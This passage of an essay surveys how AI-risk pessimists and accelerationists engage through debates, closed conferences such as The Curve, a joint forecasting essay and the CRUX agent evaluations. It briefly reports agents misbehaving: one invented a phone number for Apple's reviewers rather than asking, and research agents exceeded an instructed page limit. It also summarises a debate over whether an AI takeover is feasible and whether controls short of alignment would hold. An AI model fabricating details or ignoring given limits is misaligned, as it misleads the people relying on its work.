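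The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. The audience members' median estimate before the talk was 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median in the 2023 survey, although the researchers' question did not include the assumption about unimpeded companies. Nearly a third of those who took the first survey can't be matched to the second, and people who disliked the talk may have been more likely to leave. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and without a later survey nobody knows whether the change lasted.

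The organizers of an open letter can recruit supporters without debating an opponent. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 pause letter gathered more than 30,000 signatures and extensive press coverage. According to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), it also exposed an identity-based conflict between people most concerned about AI's existing harms and those most concerned about its future dangers. Some signatories may have already supported a pause, so the number of people who signed publicly doesn't measure how many the letter persuaded.

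### Whether to debate in public

Pinker's complaints about debates are mostly fair. The Toronto motion reduced the subject to two positions, and the flags at LessOnline ended an argument just as it was becoming clear. Appearance also matters to a live audience, and a careful argument about probabilities may not make up for a poor impression. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, complains that people dismiss worried researchers because some of them are odd, while the industry's leaders are more photogenic and better trained for the media.

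Writing avoids some of these problems because it gives each side a fixed text to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that they wanted to engage with their critics but had found no standard argument to respond to until Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. A critic then reproduced their essay on LessWrong, in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, with objections next to the disputed passages. Letters can also change the mind of someone who hasn't taken a public position. Hanania says his conversations with Pinker and Hanson shifted his views on AI quite a bit.

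The best argument for public debate is that broadcasters will cover the subject anyway, often with only one side present. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that the presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god", and complains that the media rarely question such claims. The same thing happens on the other side. Pinker made his case as a podcast guest four days after publishing his second letter (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*). Audiences might have learned more from either man if he had faced a well-prepared opponent.

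Alexander's reason for wanting a stage also has some merit, because an audience notices when a debater avoids an awkward question. But this works only on people who agree to debate. By Shapira's account, when he invited Marcus Hutchins, the security researcher who helped to stop the WannaCry computer virus in 2017, Hutchins said he would "sooner watch paint dry" and blocked him. Alexander was able to hold Pinker to his old predictions in writing, and Pinker answered at length.

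A written exchange that ends in a checkable prediction is better than a live debate for finding out who is right, as Christiano and Yudkowsky showed with their Olympiad forecasts. A live debate seems to inform the public better than an unopposed interview, though no one has measured this properly for AI. An organiser could measure it by randomly assigning volunteers to a debate, a one-sided talk or a lecture on something else, then asking them all the same questions three months later.

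## Invitation-only conferences and workshops

Pinker refused to debate on stage partly because audiences reward performance. Closed meetings have no audience, but most of the evidence about them comes from participants who enjoyed attending.

### Puerto Rico and Asilomar

The Future of Life Institute held its first large AI conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The institute wanted people who feared superintelligence to meet people building AI. Attendees included Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Russell, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule.

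Many participants signed an open letter that called for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial. LeCun signed it too. Musk gave $10 million, which helped pay for 37 research projects later that year. The letter led to some joint action, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down, so people could sign it whether their P(doom) was 50% or close to zero.

Two years later the institute invited more than 100 people to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975. This time it wanted a list of principles. Participants discussed drafts in small groups, and the institute kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. It published these with the names of the people who signed.

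The 90% rule favoured wording that opponents could interpret differently. Under one principle, efforts against catastrophic risks should be "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who puts the risk at 25% could take that as a reason to halt development, while someone who puts it at 0.1% could think a few research grants were enough. Under another principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Musk, Hassabis and Sam Altman all signed, and their companies now compete with one another.

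At both meetings, the people who feared superintelligence were mostly talking to AI researchers who thought the fear was premature. Neither meeting was a dialogue with accelerationists in today's sense, since e/acc didn't exist until 2022. One possible exception was the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who went to Puerto Rico and has since argued that people should accept AI as their successor.

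### How The Curve works

The organisers of The Curve, an annual conference in Berkeley, set out to include accelerationists. The first conference, in 2024, had 220 guests, according to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). The institute, a think tank partly inspired by the first conference, planned for 250 people the following year, but about 350 came. The third conference took place on 2–4 October 2026.

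The organisers of *The Curve* choose guests for a mix of views, professions and influence. According to the Golden Gate Institute for AI's page for the event, participants all expect AI to be transformative, work to shape its course, excel in their field and are open to learning from one another. The first condition excludes people who think AI is mostly hype. The last will tend to exclude accelerationists who regard doomers as a cult and doomers who regard accelerationists as murderers.

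Individual tickets for 2026 cost $450 to $1,200, with discounts for people who can't afford them, and the institute also seeks sponsors and donations. Guests get a roster to help them find the people they most need to meet, and the organisers encourage them to skip sessions and talk instead. Most talks lead into office hours with the speaker, and the venue stays open late into the night.

The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *Past editions* lists a selection of earlier guests, including Yoshua Bengio and Daniel Kokotajlo from the worried side, the sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. It also lists Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, and Dean Ball, who worked on it in Trump's White House.

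The 2026 speaker list has nearly ninety people, including Chilson and the economist Tyler Cowen. Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, is the only speaker from that firm, while five speakers work at Anthropic. Two Democratic members of Congress, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, are on the list, but no serving member of the Trump administration is.

In August the Golden Gate Institute for AI was also advertising Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, as a speaker. He isn't on the conference's own list, but that list was incomplete, so it's unclear whether he came.

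### When opponents met

The first conference came closest to a meeting of the two camps. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recalls in *The Curve Bends You* that the organisers brought "the worried and e/accs" together for debates, discussions and a tabletop exercise. By 2025 the main division was between San Francisco and Washington. Mowshowitz, who thinks doom more likely than not, says the first year's differences were partly reconciled and partly overtaken by events. Only reconciliation would be a success for dialogue, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the change it explains.

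One session in 2025 paired Kapoor, who calls AI a normal technology, with Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, to discuss what they agreed on. Eli Pariser reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that both thought AI systems might handle coding tasks four times as large within a year. Both saw a wide gap between rapid progress in the laboratory and use outside it. They disagreed about recursive self-improvement, which Kapoor's side thinks is a long way off if it ever happens.

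Pariser, who runs a non-profit that works on online communities, concluded that people often think the normal-technology view predicts slower progress than its authors expect. The session therefore improved at least one listener's understanding. As in FRI's 2022 tournament, the two sides agreed more about the near future than about what would follow.

At the same conference, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris debated the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee argued that intelligence alone wouldn't let an AI take over the world, because the world is chaotic and other AI systems, perhaps slightly less capable, would be watching for an attempt. Accelerationists also make the second point in their argument from competition. But Lee was arguing about whether a takeover is feasible, and someone can agree with him without wanting AI any sooner.

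*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a 2026 debate between two speakers over how to regulate the pace of AI development. One wanted urgent legislation to stop research from outrunning people's ability to make advanced AI safe. His opponent preferred market mechanisms, under which companies would be liable for harm and would insure against it, partly through a mutual insurer that made all the AI labs share the risk. Governments would regulate only what nobody could insure, such as biological risks.

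Both debaters wanted to avoid concentrated power. They agreed that too much regulation could give a government sole control of a very powerful technology, and that too little could give one lab or government that same control. Andreessen usually stresses the first danger, and MIRI thinks neither matters much compared with extinction, so the debaters had more in common than the two camps do.

Pariser found the insurance plan implausible in the time available. He noted that legal risk took more than 15 years to build up for social media companies, whereas most people he spoke to thought AI might begin to take over AI research within three to six months. One debater admitted that nobody knows how to price a policy when the risks include "maybe we all die". Liability also gives companies no direct reason to avoid extinction, because nobody would be left to sue them. Liability could still make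 them more careful about the smaller accidents that might come first.

A panellist discussing recursive self-improvement made a more specific proposal. Labs would have to wait until a new model had been public for some months before using it for their own research, which would delay its use in building the next generation. The panellist also thought researchers who want to go faster with less oversight "should feel bad" about it. Bengio pressed speakers throughout the weekend to support a ban on recursive self-improvement. Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, called for a temporary one.

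At one conference, the journalist Casey Newton heard several speakers say that people may need to limit how intelligent AI systems are allowed to become. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) writes that this could amount to a ban on superhuman AI. He adds that the speakers gave few details, that no one yet has the means to enforce such a limit, and that the US government opposes it. Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, calls the conference "relatively friendly confines" for the idea. A meeting of e/acc supporters would have been less receptive to it.

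### What the guests took away

After the 2025 conference, the organisers asked a few guests for their impressions and published them in Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had noticed that alignment researchers in the Bay Area and people on the hard right both fear that AI could badly damage society. He thought they might form a coalition. According to Pariser, the most crowded session that year was an interview with Joe Allen, an ally of Steve Bannon who opposes AI from an apocalyptic Christian point of view.

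Bannon's appearance at the Pro-Human Assembly a year later gives Clark's idea some support, though it doesn't show that The Curve contributed to that appearance. Such a coalition would also do little to reconcile doomers with accelerationists. If doomers allied with people who dislike the technology industry for other reasons, accelerationists would probably trust them less.

Sabrina Ross, who works on AI policy at Meta, wrote that people who see AI as an existential threat and people who see it as a chance for extraordinary progress often start from the same facts. Both also want AI companies to be more transparent, one side to catch early signs of danger and the other to build public trust. Mira and Tom similarly agreed on a reporting law.

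But people who agree on the facts can still disagree widely, as FRI's second experiment showed. Ross thinks the camps differ in their sense of pace, control and trust, and those differences are large when the question is whether to stop.

Another guest, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said she had heard dozens of concrete ideas about AI safety and hoped to use some in training for union members. Alexandra Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that leaders on the right and left shared her worry about how much AI assistants know about their users, and asked whether this could lead to shared solutions.

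These reports are good evidence that people from different backgrounds met and found unexpected points of agreement, but weak evidence of how often this happened, because the organisers chose whom to invite. They are also weak evidence that anyone changed their mind, since participants may have discovered that they already agreed.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of the same guests' views before and after The Curve. Mowshowitz describes the nearest thing, a pair of posters on which guests rated AI's importance on a scale modelled on the Richter scale. In 2025 almost all chose 10. In 2026 many more chose 9, at least five chose a high 8, and the average fell by 0.23 points.

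Mowshowitz calls this "substantial backsliding", but the posters can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because the guests weren't the same. If everyone had chosen 10 in 2025, and 23% of guests in 2026 were newcomers who chose 9 while the rest still chose 10, the average would have fallen by exactly 0.23 points. Kestin and Soares matched individual answers at a single book talk, so a conference that registers its guests months in advance could easily do the same.

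### The bargain over state laws

The private conversations in 2025 produced the outline of a political deal. Doomers and other safety advocates would get federal safety rules for the most advanced AI models. In return, accelerationists would get federal preemption, under which national law would override many of the state AI laws they dislike. Anton Leicht, in *A Coalition For The Future*, calls this a "grand bargain" and says almost everyone he met at the conference would have accepted it if they could.

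The deal made sense because each side cared most about a different part of it. An accelerationist who objects more to fifty sets of state rules than to one national rule could gain from it without changing their P(doom), and so could a doomer who thinks state laws are too weak to prevent a catastrophe.

But Leicht, a political analyst at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also found deep distrust. Many guests had been on opposite sides of the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. They wondered whether the other side would keep its word, and whether they could get a better result by outmanoeuvring it. A weekend of friendly conversation doesn't solve that problem, because legislators, donors and companies that weren't there would also have to keep the promises.

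In the weeks that followed, a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence confirmed many observers' worst fears about the safety movement. Angry posts about Anthropic and California's newer AI law made others doubt that accelerationists wanted to compromise. Both sides were also preparing to spend heavily on elections. Krishnan, then at the White House, wrote a more conciliatory post about his disagreements with the safety movement and how to reduce them. Among other things, he asked for more conversations between people who expect very fast progress and sceptics like Kapoor. The Curve had just hosted a three-hour conversation of this kind.

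Leicht had no deal to report when he finished his essay a few weeks after the conference. A year later, Newton found that speakers at The Curve considered everything proposed so far inadequate, including a "morally binding" accord that AI company leaders had just signed with President Trump. The bargain shows that a closed meeting can help opponents find terms they might both accept, but getting those terms into law is much harder.

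### Trust and secrecy

The organisers' main purpose is personal contact. A helper at the 2025 conference wrote in *reflections on the curve 2025* (2025) that it was more important for people in government, AI labs and AI safety to get to know one another than to share ideas. This is a sensible aim if they may need to cooperate later, perhaps in an emergency. A White House adviser is more likely to return a call from a safety researcher they have spent an evening with. The benefit is hard to test, since it may come years later and nobody knows who would have met anyway.

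Some conversations at The Curve were unusually candid. In the closing session of 2025, Clark said he was afraid of what self-improving AI systems might do. The first questioner asked why he was building them. Clark answered that Anthropic could alert politicians and the public by being open about the dangers it found, but he admitted that disclosing them might expose the company to lawsuits. Either side might have used that admission, accelerationists to argue that safety warnings are self-serving and doomers to argue that companies can't be trusted to report danger. Pariser found Clark sincere but called the plan one of the wildest ideas he had ever heard.

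People may speak less candidly as a conference becomes more important. Mowshowitz wrote that every substantive conversation he had in 2025 made him smarter, but in 2026 he met more people who repeated the same talking points. He partly blames the organisers' decision to invite more senior people, who he thinks follow AI less closely. Senior guests may also have more to lose from a careless remark, so organisers have to choose between candour and the power to act on what is said.

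Critics can also object that the organisers select people who are already willing to talk. Leicht noticed that few guests made unfair attacks on each other, in contrast to the politics outside. But a conference that invites people for their openness would look friendly even if it changed nobody's attitude. To find out whether the format reduces hostility, organisers would have to invite some hostile people, and some of them would refuse to come.

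The Curve's setting favours the doomer camp, but not enough by itself to keep supporters of faster technology away. The conference takes place at Lighthaven, a campus run by the organisation behind LessWrong, and Manifund, a charitable funding platform with roots in effective altruism, co-hosted it in 2025. An accelerationist could reasonably feel like a visitor there. But Lighthaven also hosts the movement for faster technological and economic progress. The Roots of Progress Institute's *Progress Conference 2026*, also invitation-only, was due to start there four days after The Curve ended, with about 400 guests.

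Secrecy makes it especially hard to judge what closed meetings achieve. Earlier editions of The Curve had a separate track under the Chatham House Rule, but in 2026 the whole conference used the rule by default, according to Mowshowitz. Newton could report that several speakers favoured limits on AI's intelligence, but not who they were. Readers therefore can't tell whether the speakers included someone from Andreessen Horowitz, whose support would be a remarkable concession, or all worked at safety organisations, where such support would be expected. The same problem applies to Pariser's anonymous debater who preferred insurance to legislation.

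An anonymous speaker can also abandon a concession the following week without outsiders noticing. Participants can avoid this by talking in private and then publishing what they are willing to sign. Some participants in a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University did this in a joint essay.

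## Joint essays and jointly run tests

The Georgetown meeting was about how far AI systems will take over AI research. The university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) invited people from leading AI companies, government, universities and non-profits for a day and a half of private discussion. Three of the guests later worked on the joint essay: Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*; Sayash Kapoor, who argues with Arvind Narayanan that AI is a normal technology; and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic. At the workshop they looked for questions about the next few years that they strongly disagreed on, and were surprised to find none.

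Carlini then wrote a draft based on his conversations with both teams at Georgetown, The Curve and elsewhere. The teams rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on 12 November 2025. It contains eleven points of agreement. The signatories were doomers and sceptics, and no accelerationist took part. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread gradually, but they don't campaign for faster development.

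### Why the near future didn't divide them

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workshop participants with strong views fell into two groups: one expected rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Each group could explain away evidence for the other's view. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic sees a sign of limited intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress blames poor software and expects engineers to fix it soon. If AI takes over more research tasks, the sceptic can reply that those were the ones that were easy to define and check.

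A rule from computer science, Amdahl's law, helps to explain why the two groups can make the same short-term forecasts. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest continues at human speed, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI does its share of research a hundred times faster, research as a whole goes only about 3.3 times faster when that share is 70%, about 9 times faster at 90%, and about 50 times faster at 99%. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few tasks, so two people can agree that AI will automate the first 70% and still expect very different futures.

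Doomers tend to think that faster research will soon remove the remaining bottlenecks. Sceptics think that some tasks will stay hard to automate, or that researchers will keep finding new kinds of work that only people can do. Toner and colleagues also describe a "fizzle", in which AI automates more and more of the research but each round of improvements is too small to drive the next.

### What the two teams agreed on

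Both teams agree that AI will be a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything top human experts can do, at least as well, and faster and cheaper. These agreements follow largely from the definition, because a machine that could replace nearly every expert could hardly have ordinary effects.

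The dispute is over when, or whether, strong AGI will arrive. In November 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and their co-author Eli Lifland's was 2035, each two to four years later than in April. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI by enlarging language models. They think it would need long experience of the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

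The teams thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would match or beat human experts on nearly all the benchmarks that companies then used to compare models. Kapoor and Narayanan regard high scores as poor evidence that AI can do the corresponding job. Kokotajlo's team accept that there is a gap between benchmark scores and job performance but think it is smaller, and they treat some benchmarks as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

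Both teams also expected AI to remain unreliable at some ordinary tasks. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight to Paris. Kokotajlo's team thinks developers will probably fix such failures within ten years, and the other team thinks this will take much longer. Both teams said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. They expected the world early that year to look much as it did in 2025, with AI still unable to discover new science independently.

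Both groups also agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people and companies to adopt it gradually, as they adopted earlier general-purpose technologies. Kokotajlo's team expect it to lead very quickly to something more important than any previous invention.

Some of these forecasts are vague enough that almost anyone could agree with them. Someone who sees a 45% chance of strong AGI arriving before 2029 and someone who sees a 1% chance can both say it "probably" won't. Kokotajlo's team said they agreed with this forecast "only barely".

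The teams agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Kapoor and Narayanan think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. Kokotajlo's team agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Both teams oppose letting today's AI control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. Kokotajlo's team would consider handing important decisions to a future system once researchers had rigorously shown it was safe. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

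The policy agreements have fewer stated exceptions. Both teams want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine those developers' systems, the law to protect whistleblowers, and governments to hire more technical experts. The workshop guests, though, disagreed about how much disclosure should be compulsory and how much should be public rather than shared only with officials.

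Both teams generally welcomed the spread of AI through the economy but disagree about its speed. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* team rejects the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. Their last point of agreement with Kapoor and Narayanan was that rapid improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous if it happened in secret. Kokotajlo's team expects automated research to cause explosive progress, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to prevent it.

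### From promised metrics to CRUX

The essay ended with a promise. The two teams were working together on metrics that would show, in advance, which of their futures was coming. Five months later, in April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, launched a project called CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations. It gives AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world and examines in detail what they do. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a series of actions, such as running programs or filling in web forms.)

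CRUX grew out of the same circle, but Kapoor and Narayanan conceived it and their group at Princeton runs it, so it is not a joint project of the two teams. The 17 founding members come from universities, government, non-profits and industry, and include Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who both helped organise the Georgetown workshop. Carlini commented on the first experiment and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project, but none of the *AI 2027* team is a member. The launch paper describes the members as having a range of expectations about AI, though it identifies none as an accelerationist. Coefficient Giving is one of the funders, so effective altruists' money has helped pay for tests that sceptics design.

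CRUX began without an agreement on what each result would mean. In an adversarial collaboration, Kokotajlo and Narayanan would each have said in advance how a success or a failure would change their forecasts. The two teams don't appear to have published any metric for this.

In the first experiment, the researchers asked an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. Programming was easier than the other steps, which included publishing a privacy policy, completing Apple's forms and taking the app through a review by Apple's staff. The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

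The agent made two notable errors. It couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the right one, though the app still passed the review. People stepped in four other times because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The finished app worked well apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

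The experiment cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app took only $25 of that. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The agent eventually identified this expense and cut it from $35 an hour to $3. Setting everything up took the researchers about eight hours and $50. At $25 per app, a spammer could submit a thousand for $25,000, so the researchers warned Apple a month before they published.

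This was a useful warning to Apple, but it did little to settle the dispute between the teams. Kokotajlo could point to an AI system that dealt with a real institution for ten days with little help, and Narayanan could point to the invented phone number. The joint essay had predicted both kinds of behaviour.

### Can agents do research?

A later CRUX study came closer to the main disagreement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two then unpublished papers by human researchers. One question was whether researchers can separate a language model's personality traits and adjust them by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm for when a model that analyses tables of data is becoming less accurate. The agents could not look up the answers, and their graders had spent months on the same questions.

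Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for computing. Both did all the engineering without human help, except for one fault in the supporting software. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired the rented computers when they crashed. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

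The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the human experts gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both. The agent that studied personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other dismissed six approaches within fourteen hours. It had 110 hours left, but it never changed course, and wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it had tried could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". AI reviewers repeatedly told both agents that their drafts were not good enough, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

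Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in case the first system's software had caused its failure. This agent found better data but also failed to produce anything new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before properly testing its best idea.

One reader of the joint essay had asked whether AI would still be normal technology if it could do 60 to 70% of AI research, including the programming and the experiments, while people still had to supply the creative ideas. The CRUX agents roughly matched this description. By Amdahl's law, automating 70% of the work would make research at most about 3.3 times faster, however good the agents became at their share. That would be a major change in the industry, but well short of an intelligence explosion.

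The study gives the sceptics moderate support. Before it began, twelve collaborators gave a median probability of 30% that the agents would write an acceptable paper, so failure was expected. If a doomer had put the chance of acceptance at 50% for each paper and a sceptic had put it at 10%, one rejection would favour the sceptic by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Two independent rejections would raise that to about 3.2 to 1, but these two were not independent because the same model wrote both papers.

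Doomers can also dispute what the agents' failure means. Anthropic had deliberately limited the research abilities of its stronger model, Fable 5, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best. The human experts knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. One member of the core team, Stephan Rabanser, was also a co-author of one of the human papers. Companies might also speed up AI progress a great deal by automating only the tasks whose results a computer can check. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that this would lead to explosive progress, but they accept that it "remains to be seen" whether such progress requires open-ended research.

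The collaborators also disagreed about why the agents failed. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others blamed faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early idea. If the agents give up too soon, better training might fix that within a year, but a lack of creativity might last much longer. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for their position in this debate and say they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future tests. Larsen or Kokotajlo would be an obvious choice.

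### How the forecasts look in October 2026

The forecast about benchmarks has held up best. The teams had thought that AI might master "even" the third version of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that people can solve but AI systems found hard. When ARC Prize released that version in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing its memory. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies. It is still short of mastery, but the forecast runs until 2028.

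Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about benchmarks also look justified. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Kapoor and colleagues note that the benchmark's tests also pass many AI solutions that software maintainers would reject.

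It's too early to judge the forecasts about routine tasks and strong AGI, which concern 2029. The invented phone number is just the sort of failure the teams had in mind when they wrote about booking flights. The CRUX researchers also saw both of their research agents exceed a nine-page limit they had been told to respect. But a handful of runs is too few to show how often such failures happen.

The forecast that AI would not discover new science independently before 2029 is now in doubt. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an AI model, many with proofs that a computer can check, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. If even a few of the important results are correct and new, the forecast will be wrong for mathematics, provided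 that mathematics counts as science. Mathematical proofs are unusually easy to verify, so this success is compatible with the failures in the CRUX study.

The evidence from laboratory science is weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Whether the discovery counts as evidence therefore depends on what "independently" means, and the joint essay doesn't define it.

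Another prediction now in doubt is that AI would not work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. In January 2026, two months after the essay, hundreds of agents at the software company Cursor worked for a week without interruption to build a web browser. The browser could display simple sites but was far from ready for the public. The two teams could reasonably disagree about whether this counts against the prediction, because they never defined "long" or said how good the work had to be.

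Events can show whether anyone is following an agreement about what people ought to do, though they can't refute it. Toner and colleagues list the gap between a company's private and public models as an indicator because a widening gap could mean that progress is speeding up out of sight. They consider it one of the easier indicators to collect. OpenAI had not released the model that wrote the mathematics manuscripts, and the public learned about that gap because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

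### Joint texts with people who want faster progress

Two earlier joint works involved people closer to the accelerationist side. One was *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, an email exchange that *Asterisk* published in June 2024 between its editor, Clara Collier, and Jason Crawford, the founder of The Roots of Progress. Collier is an effective altruist, and Crawford belongs to a movement that wants faster scientific and economic progress. They did not try to agree on a statement, so neither had a reason to leave out the hardest subjects.

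Crawford and Collier disagreed about whether P(doom) means anything. Crawford reported that people in his movement often refuse to give a number because too many relevant factors are unknown. Collier also doubted such numbers, which she thought could create a false sense of rigour. But she answered that complete uncertainty would make it impossible to forecast AI progress at all, even over the next few decades. She thought it would make more sense for people who refuse to say that the arguments for doom are wrong, since the two sides could then discuss the evidence.

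They also differed over how far people can steer technology. Collier favours speeding up protective inventions ahead of dangerous ones. Crawford accepts this in principle but finds it hard to predict which inventions will be which. He worries that the idea "quickly slides into" calls to slow or halt a whole field.

Crawford nevertheless supported thorough testing of AI models before release, monitoring afterwards, and stronger defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed licences for chips or training runs, and any new agency with the power to approve AI systems before release. Collier thought a competent regulator could be good for an industry, as in aviation. But she conceded that fear of nuclear weapons had led to bad rules for nuclear power, and that her own side could make a similar mistake.

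Their clearest agreement was about far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs in the air. Collier wants it as a defence against engineered pandemics, and Crawford wants it to get rid of everyday respiratory diseases. They could support the same research without agreeing about extinction.

In October 2024 Dean Ball and Kokotajlo wrote a short article in *Time*, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*. Ball, who later worked in Trump's White House, was a critic of SB 1047, the vetoed California AI safety bill. He and Kokotajlo proposed that AI companies tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and publish their reasons for thinking a model is safe. The two also wanted legal protection for employees who reveal dangers.

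Part of this is now law in California. SB 53, passed in 2025, protects whistleblowers at the leading AI companies and makes the largest developers publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report on new models when they release them. But a company that discovers a dangerous ability in its laboratory still doesn't have to tell the public straight away. Toner and colleagues add that the law does little to show how far companies have automated their own research. The proposal that companies disclose goals and rules had also not been generally adopted by August 2026, when Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* was still recommending it.

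The resemblance is not good evidence that Ball and Kokotajlo influenced the law, because SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections before they wrote their article. They did show that a critic of that bill and a prominent doomer could both support a narrower set of rules.

### Is the overlap enough?

Signatories to a joint statement may reach agreement only by leaving out whatever they disagree about. We can check this against the AI Futures Project's earlier reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, which lists six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims that the *AI 2027* side rejects. The joint essay covers four of them at least briefly: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are limits to how fast it can improve, that superintelligence is a confused or impossible idea, and that people can control AI without solving alignment. It barely covers the other two: that governments should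 give speculative risks a low priority and that they should not prepare for dangers that are still remote.

The objection is therefore unfair to the forecasts, because the signatories state most of their factual disagreements. It is stronger against the policy section, because they don't discuss whether to slow AI down, the question on which doomers and accelerationists are furthest apart.

A defender of the essay can reply that governments can act on the measures both sides support, even if the sides disagree about other things, and that those measures would be useful in either future. The Institute for Progress (IFP) took a similar approach in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. IFP's "low-regret" recommendations include cooperation between national AI institutes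 on managing the risks of such research.

As with the forecasters in FRI's second experiment, this works for modest measures such as audits and incident reports, but not for a pause. Even these measures have drawbacks. Toner and colleagues warn that strict disclosure laws might make companies more guarded, for example by giving lawyers more say over what the companies share.

Shared measures can still produce evidence that would change someone's mind. Kapoor and Narayanan have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, so they would know when to reconsider if a law made companies report how much of their research is automated. Kokotajlo's team would worry that by then it might be too late to act.

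## Whether real incidents moved people more than argument did

Kapoor and Narayanan have named a development that would make them doubt their own thesis, and the sceptics in FRI's 2023 experiment also said what would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues found that theoretical arguments for AI risk had mostly failed to persuade the sceptics, but that they expected to raise their forecasts if AI systems actually showed dangerous abilities.

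| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (sceptics) | Chance of it (concerned) | P(doom) if it happens (sceptics) | P(doom) if it happens (concerned) |
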